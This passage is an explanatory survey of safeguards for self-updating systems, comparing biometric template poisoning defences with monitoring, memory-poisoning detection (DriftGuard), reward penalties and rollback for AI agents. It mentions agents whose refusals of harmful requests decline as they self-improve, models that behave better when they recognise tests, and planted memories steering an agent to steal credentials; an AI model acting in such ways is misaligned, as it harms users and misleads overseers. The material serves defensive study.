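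Separate limits are important for agents. The self-improving agents that Shao and colleagues studied got better at their work while refusing fewer harmful requests. An average score could have hidden the drop in refusals, but a separate test of 160 requests was enough to reveal it.

Frozen tests are much less likely to catch narrow changes. If a poisoned memory affects one request in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests has a 9.5% chance of including an affected request. Developers can add tests for dangers they know about, but they are unlikely to test for a false claim about an obscure company. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may also behave better in tests.

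Frequent releases also lead to more false alarms. If a company releases a version every five hours and the check on each version has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it can expect a false alarm about every three weeks. Loosening the limits would prevent some of these but would let more harmful versions through.

On balance, hold-out monitoring works better for agents than for biometric templates, especially against a broad loss of skill or a general fall in refusals. The developer needs tests that the agent can neither see nor edit, a separate limit for each type of severe failure, and a saved version of the agent to restore.

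### Limiting how far recent updates may move a template

*Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) presented a defence that needs no labelled examples for a self-updating face system. Russu, a co-author, explains such a defence in a doctoral thesis. The system compares the template's current centre with its position k updates earlier. If the distance exceeds a limit s, the system restores the earlier centre and can alert an administrator. The method assumes that an attack pushes the centre steadily in one direction, while the owner's samples pull it in different directions and partly cancel out.

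Suppose the template has a fixed window of n = 10, the update radius is 1 and k = 5. Each attack sample moves the centre by up to 0.1, so a full-speed attack moves it by 0.5 in five updates. If the owner's samples each lie half a radius from the centre in unrelated directions, five of them typically move it by about 0.11 (0.05 × √5). A limit of 0.25 would distinguish the full-speed attack from the owner's typical updates.

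Russu illustrates the method with one attacker and one victim. The system detected the attack after four attack samples and restored an earlier centre. Russu also acknowledges that an attacker can avoid detection by using samples closer to the centre, although the attack then takes many more of them. The example above shows how many. To stay within the limit of 0.25, the attacker can move the centre by 0.05 per sample, so a displacement of two radii takes 40 samples instead of 20. In general, the limit slows the attack by a factor of

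k/(n × s)

with s measured in radii. A longer comparison period works better because the movement from an attack grows in proportion to k, while random scatter grows only with its square root. With k = 20 and a limit of 0.3, the attack takes almost seven times as many samples. But the owner's samples would typically move the centre by about 0.22, uncomfortably close to the limit, and each alarm would discard up to 20 updates.

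Lovisotto and colleagues object that a new beard can push all of the owner's samples in the same direction instead of scattering them, so the limit may block updates that the owner needs. They also note that neither Biggio and colleagues nor Kloft and Laskov measured how often their safeguards would stop genuine updates.

Because the comparison point moves with the template, the method limits how fast an attacker can shift the template, but not how far. A designer could measure from the enrolled template instead, which would limit the total shift but also how much ageing the template could follow. An operator could also limit how much an agent's weights or instructions change in each release. That would prevent sudden large changes, but a harmful rule can be short enough to fit within the limit.

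### Checking the direction of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a test based on direction, which does not depend on how far the template has moved. Each attack sample has to pull the template towards the attacker's face, so successive samples should lie in nearly the same direction from the centre. The test measures this with the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

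Here a and b are the vectors from the template's centre to two successive samples. A cosine near 1 means they point in almost the same direction. With the centre at (0, 0), samples at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2) give a cosine of about 0.996. If the second sample is at (−0.1, 0.8) instead, the cosine is 0. When the cosine is above a threshold, the system treats the samples as an attack and removes them.

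The researchers compared attack sequences with more than a million genuine updates. They grouped the genuine pictures by features that might also push a template in one direction, such as age or facial hair. The table gives equal error rates, at which the share of attack pairs missed equals the share of genuine pairs wrongly flagged.

| Genuine variation | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
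| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses cause the most confusion. The researchers think this is because sunglasses were rare in the networks' training pictures, so the networks never learned to ignore them.

With the threshold set at the equal error rate, the test detected over 99% of attacks at the second sample, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's ordinary pictures. An equal error rate of 7.7% would suggest a lower detection rate for a single comparison, so the first pair in an attack may be easier to recognise than later pairs.

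The false alarms would be manageable if the system did no more than discard the flagged samples. At a false alarm rate of 7.7%, a phone that learned from ten of its owner's samples a day would wrongly flag about five pairs a week. The rate could be higher in real use, because the researchers shuffled the genuine pictures within each group. Successive pictures are often taken minutes apart in the same light, so they may be more alike than the shuffled ones.

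The simulated attackers also made no attempt to avoid the test. Suppose an attacker alternates between samples offset from the current centre by (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Their cosine is about −0.5, so the test detects no common direction, yet each sample moves the template half as far towards the target as the best one would. Producing such samples with a physical disguise would be harder than calculating them. But if the owner unlocks the phone between two attack samples, a test that compares only successive samples could miss the attack even if the attacker did nothing to avoid detection.

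#### What direction could mean for an agent

For an agent that trains its weights, the obvious counterpart, a high cosine between successive weight changes, is not suspicious in itself, because useful training also pushes the weights repeatedly in the same direction. An operator could instead look for movement towards behavior known to be bad, such as refusing fewer harmful requests. This would require labelled examples of the bad behavior and would miss kinds that nobody had labelled.

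Direction is even less informative for a written memory. The numbers that a retrieval system assigns to a text mainly reflect its subject, so a rule that allows a refund may get almost the same numbers as one that forbids it. A better test is to check whether the agent would act differently without the memory.

### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built around that question. The paper uses "memory drift" to mean that a misleading memory changes what an agent does, which is narrower than drift in biometrics. In one example, an agent books a flight after retrieving five memories. The memory that supplies an attacker's payment address looks routine, while a harmless one looks suspicious. Only neutralising the routine-looking memory prevents the theft of the user's credentials.

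The system prepares its training data offline in four steps:

1. Stop an agent just before an action and record its situation.
2. Have a language model rewrite one of the retrieved memories to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts.
3. Continue the task from the same point with the original memory and with the rewritten one.
4. Record whether the rewriting changed the next action, removed a successful attack, removed a policy violation or turned a failed task into a success.

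The researchers ran each comparison three times and took the majority result. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these four outcomes from the task, the agent's history and the retrieved memories. This model scores each memory before the agent acts, and a larger model rewrites any memory whose highest score reaches a threshold.

The training model needs the agent's history because the same memory can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. On one dataset, leaving out the history cut average precision, a measure of how well the harmful memories rank above the rest, from 0.61 to 0.47.

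Detectors still miss many harmful memories and flag many harmless ones. On MPBench, the hardest of three test collections, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful memories when it also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, prompted with examples, found 40%. About 4% of the memories in that test were harmful, so only about one in five of the memories DriftGuard flagged would have been harmful.

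The defence as a whole worked much better than this suggests. The table shows results for the planted-memory attack from *Hidden in Memory*. The auditor in the middle column is a language model that inspects the retrieved memories directly.

| Test collection | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With the auditor | With DriftGuard | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
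| Mem2ActBench | 77.4% | 13.9% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 56.1% |
| STATE-Bench | 23.4% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 45.7% | 54.0% |
| DBBench | 35.8% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 42.5% | 60.3% |

DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 8.5 seconds for the auditor. The direct way to find the memory at fault is to replay the task without each memory in turn, which took about 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

The thresholds were very low, between 0.033 and 0.093, so the system rewrote memories even when their estimated risk was small. The system can tolerate some false alarms because a rewritten memory often remains useful, but far fewer tasks succeeded when the researchers had it rewrite almost every memory. They also set each threshold on data from the same collection as the test data. A company with a different kind of agent would have to produce its own examples of attacks and replay them, and Pan and colleagues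 warn that the rewriting may not stay safe with new tasks or attacks.

DriftGuard also changes only one memory at a time when it prepares its training data, so it could miss lessons that are dangerous only in combination. The procedure rewrites only the copy that the agent is about to read. Finding and removing the stored original is a separate job.

### Keeping some data fixed

Monitoring reacts to changes after they happen, while fixed reference data limit them in advance. Someone outside the system has checked these data, and the system's updates can never replace them. For a template, they could be the enrolment samples. The designer keeps all of these and adds a limited number of samples the system collects itself, deleting the oldest of the added samples when the limit is reached.

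The limit is easy to calculate for an averaged template. Let E be the number of enrolled samples and S the largest permitted number of self-collected ones. An attacker who fills every self-collected place can move the centre by at most

D = S/E

radii. At that point the attack samples lie D + 1 radii from the original centre, and averaging them with the enrolled samples gives S(D + 1)/(E + S), which equals D. With ten enrolled samples, two self-collected samples allow a displacement of at most 0.2 radii and ten allow one radius, however long the attack lasts.

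The same limit applies to the owner. The system can follow a gradual change in the owner's face only up to 1 + S/E radii from the original centre, and an attacker can get a face accepted up to exactly the same distance. Fixed data therefore don't help the system tell an ageing owner from an attacker, but they let the designer decide how much change to allow before someone must enrol the owner again.

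This calculation doesn't apply to nearest-sample matching, where one attack sample can be enough. Deleting old self-collected samples still helps there, because an accidental error has less time to cause others. But if an attacker keeps using the phone, their new samples will replace the deleted ones.

For an agent, the fixed data could be checked examples that the developer includes in every round of training. These examples need to cover the subjects the agent might get wrong. In the rating experiments, 10,000 ordinary ratings did not correct a false claim about financial news.

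#### Mixing checked data into training

Theory generally supports mixing in real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises proofs that mixing real and synthetic data in each round reduces collapse in a broad range of simple models. But the safe amount of synthetic data is uncertain. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of regression in which even a small constant share of synthetic data did lasting harm, and notes that more favourable results also rest on simplified models.

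New real data may also become less independent over time. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds conditions under which repeated training on mixed data improves a simplified language model, but warns that people's writing may change as they read more AI-generated text. Fresh human text collected to correct a model could then contain some of the model's own patterns. Data from before the model's release avoid this problem but go out of date.

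Another option is to let the model generate the data and have an outside verifier filter them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simple prediction problem. The model estimates a set of numbers, θ*, and the verifier has its own imperfect estimate of them, θc. The verifier accepts a generated example only if it is close enough to what θc predicts, and the model then retrains on the accepted examples.

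At first, filtering reduces random error, so the model can improve even if the verifier is slightly wrong. In the long run, the model's estimate moves to the verifier's value, θc, rather than the true value, θ*. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. If the verifier is 0.3 units from the truth, retraining can reduce a model's error from 1 unit to about 0.3. A model that started only 0.1 units from the truth would get worse.

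The researchers also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The pictures degraded badly without filtering, but with it they became clear and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Experiments with a small language model that summarised news articles also fitted the theory that early gains level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

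*Grounded Scaling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that verification moves the collapse towards the verifier's own errors. It gives a lower limit on the reward the model would truly deserve in the long run:

true reward ≥ verifier's reward − C√(2ε)

Here C is the largest possible size of the reward, and ε is the divergence between the verifier's judgments and the truth. If C = 1, ε = 0.02 and the verifier gives an average reward of 0.9, the true average is at least 0.7. The advantage over pure self-training is that a developer can estimate ε by testing the verifier on difficult examples with known answers, though the estimate's accuracy depends on which examples the developer chooses.

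#### Penalising distance from the original model

A developer can also use the original model as the fixed reference. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × divergence from the original model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, an action that earns one more unit of reward than the alternative has its original odds multiplied by e^(1/λ). Suppose the original model takes a harmful action 1% of the time, and a faulty grader gives that action one extra unit of reward. With λ = 0.5, training raises its frequency to about 7%. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%.

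A strong penalty can prevent a faulty reward from dominating the system's behavior, but it limits useful changes just as much. A good action that started at 1% and earned the same reward would also rise only to 7%.

The reference model has to stay the same. If the developer replaces it with the latest release each time, the multiplications compound. After four releases with λ = 0.5, the probability of the harmful action would reach about 97%, although each release stayed fairly close to the one before. The movement limit for templates has the same weakness, because its comparison point moves too.

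### Undoing a bad update

An operator who finds a bad item still has to remove its effects. This is easiest for a gallery that keeps each sample separately, since the system can delete the bad sample and recompute the template. But the bad sample may have caused the system to accept others, and deleting it doesn't remove them. The safest repair is to restore the gallery to its state before the first bad sample and recheck every sample added since.

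| What the system changed | How the operator can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric gallery | Delete the sample and recompute the template | Samples accepted because of it |
| Written memory | Delete or correct the entry | Summaries, lessons and copies based on it |
| Separate added weights | Remove them | Data and memories that the altered model produced |
| Main weights | Load an earlier version | The same data and memories, while later useful learning is lost |

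#### Finding what came from a bad memory

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where traces of a memory can survive, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, learned lessons and shared stores. Deleting the visible entry can therefore leave a false belief in place. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a related problem and suggests a guardrail that checks whether retrieved records are still valid before the agent sees them.

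Records of where each item came from make this search easier. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores the agent that created each memory, the channel it used, how trusted that agent was at the time and every later change. If an agent turns out to be compromised, the operator can isolate everything it wrote. These fields would help less with a false memory planted by a web page. The uncompromised assistant that read the page would be listed as the memory's creator, so the record also has to name the page.

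*memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways to recover a memory store after someone had planted 30 harmful entries. Its score combines three shares, for harmful entries removed, useful ones kept and harmful ones that did not come back:

score = harmonic mean(removed, kept) × did not come back

If a method removes 80% of the harmful entries, keeps 90% of the useful ones and prevents 90% of the harm from returning, it scores 0.76. Doing nothing or deleting everything scores zero. The best method, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of harmful entry. The fifth kind was a useful memory from a trusted source with a harmful instruction hidden inside it, and no automatic method could remove the instruction without destroying the useful part. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

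*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective repair. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the system traces the memories and actions that depended on it. It sets aside a derived memory if it has lost its support and still contains a specific detail, such as a number or date, found only in the faulty source. It also marks unsupported steps of the earlier task as invalid and repeats the step that produced the faulty memory to create a corrected version.

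Suppose an agent has wrongly recorded a refund limit of $500 instead of $50. The repair would find a later summary that says "approve up to $500". But a lesson such as "approve refunds generously" contains no number to match, so it could stay active. Repeating a step also can't recover money the agent has already paid out.

There is little evidence on how well recovery works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back changes, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The *memorywire* test, published the same month, adds a little evidence using 30 planted entries, but it does not measure recovery in a system that people had been using for months.

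#### Returning to earlier weights

When training has spread a bad example across a model's weights, the usual remedy is to load an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. How much learning this discards depends on how long the problem went unnoticed. If a company trains a new version every five hours and discovers the problem after a week, going back to the version from before the problem discards the learning from about 33 versions. The company could retrain from that point without the bad examples, but only if it had kept the data and could tell which examples were bad.

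Storing updates in separate added weights makes smaller repairs possible. A developer could keep one set of weights for each customer or month and remove only the affected set. This stops working once the developer merges that set into the main model or trains other sets on the altered model's output.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback is complete only after the operator has tested everything that could still carry the bad influence, including saved data, inherited weights and other agents. For example, an agent with restored weights might read a lesson that it wrote while its weights were faulty, and repeat the same mistake. An operator therefore needs matching saved versions of the weights, memory and tools, together with tests for the behavior that prompted the rollback.

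### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must build them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (a feedback loop). The Act also requires suitable measures against any such loops, but it doesn't prescribe specific safeguards such as hold-out tests or fixed data.

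Many self-updating systems fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric verification that only confirms people are who they claim to be, such as unlocking a phone with a face. The list also does not include ordinary coding assistants, but it generally covers agents that rank job applicants or assess people's credit.

The original start date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than 2 December 2027, or no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date that applies to a developer depends on whether lawmakers adopted the proposal, and with what changes.

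The Act also lets developers plan changes in advance. If the first official assessment of a high-risk system covers a change, making that change later does not count as a substantial modification and so does not require a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

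This kind of plan suits a program that reads medical scans and retrains on scans from new hospitals, because the manufacturer can state in advance which data it will use and how accurate each version must be. Writing one for an agent that creates its own rules and tools is much harder, since nobody can list those changes beforehand. The developer could instead specify which parts the agent may change, which tests every change must pass and when the system must return to an earlier version.
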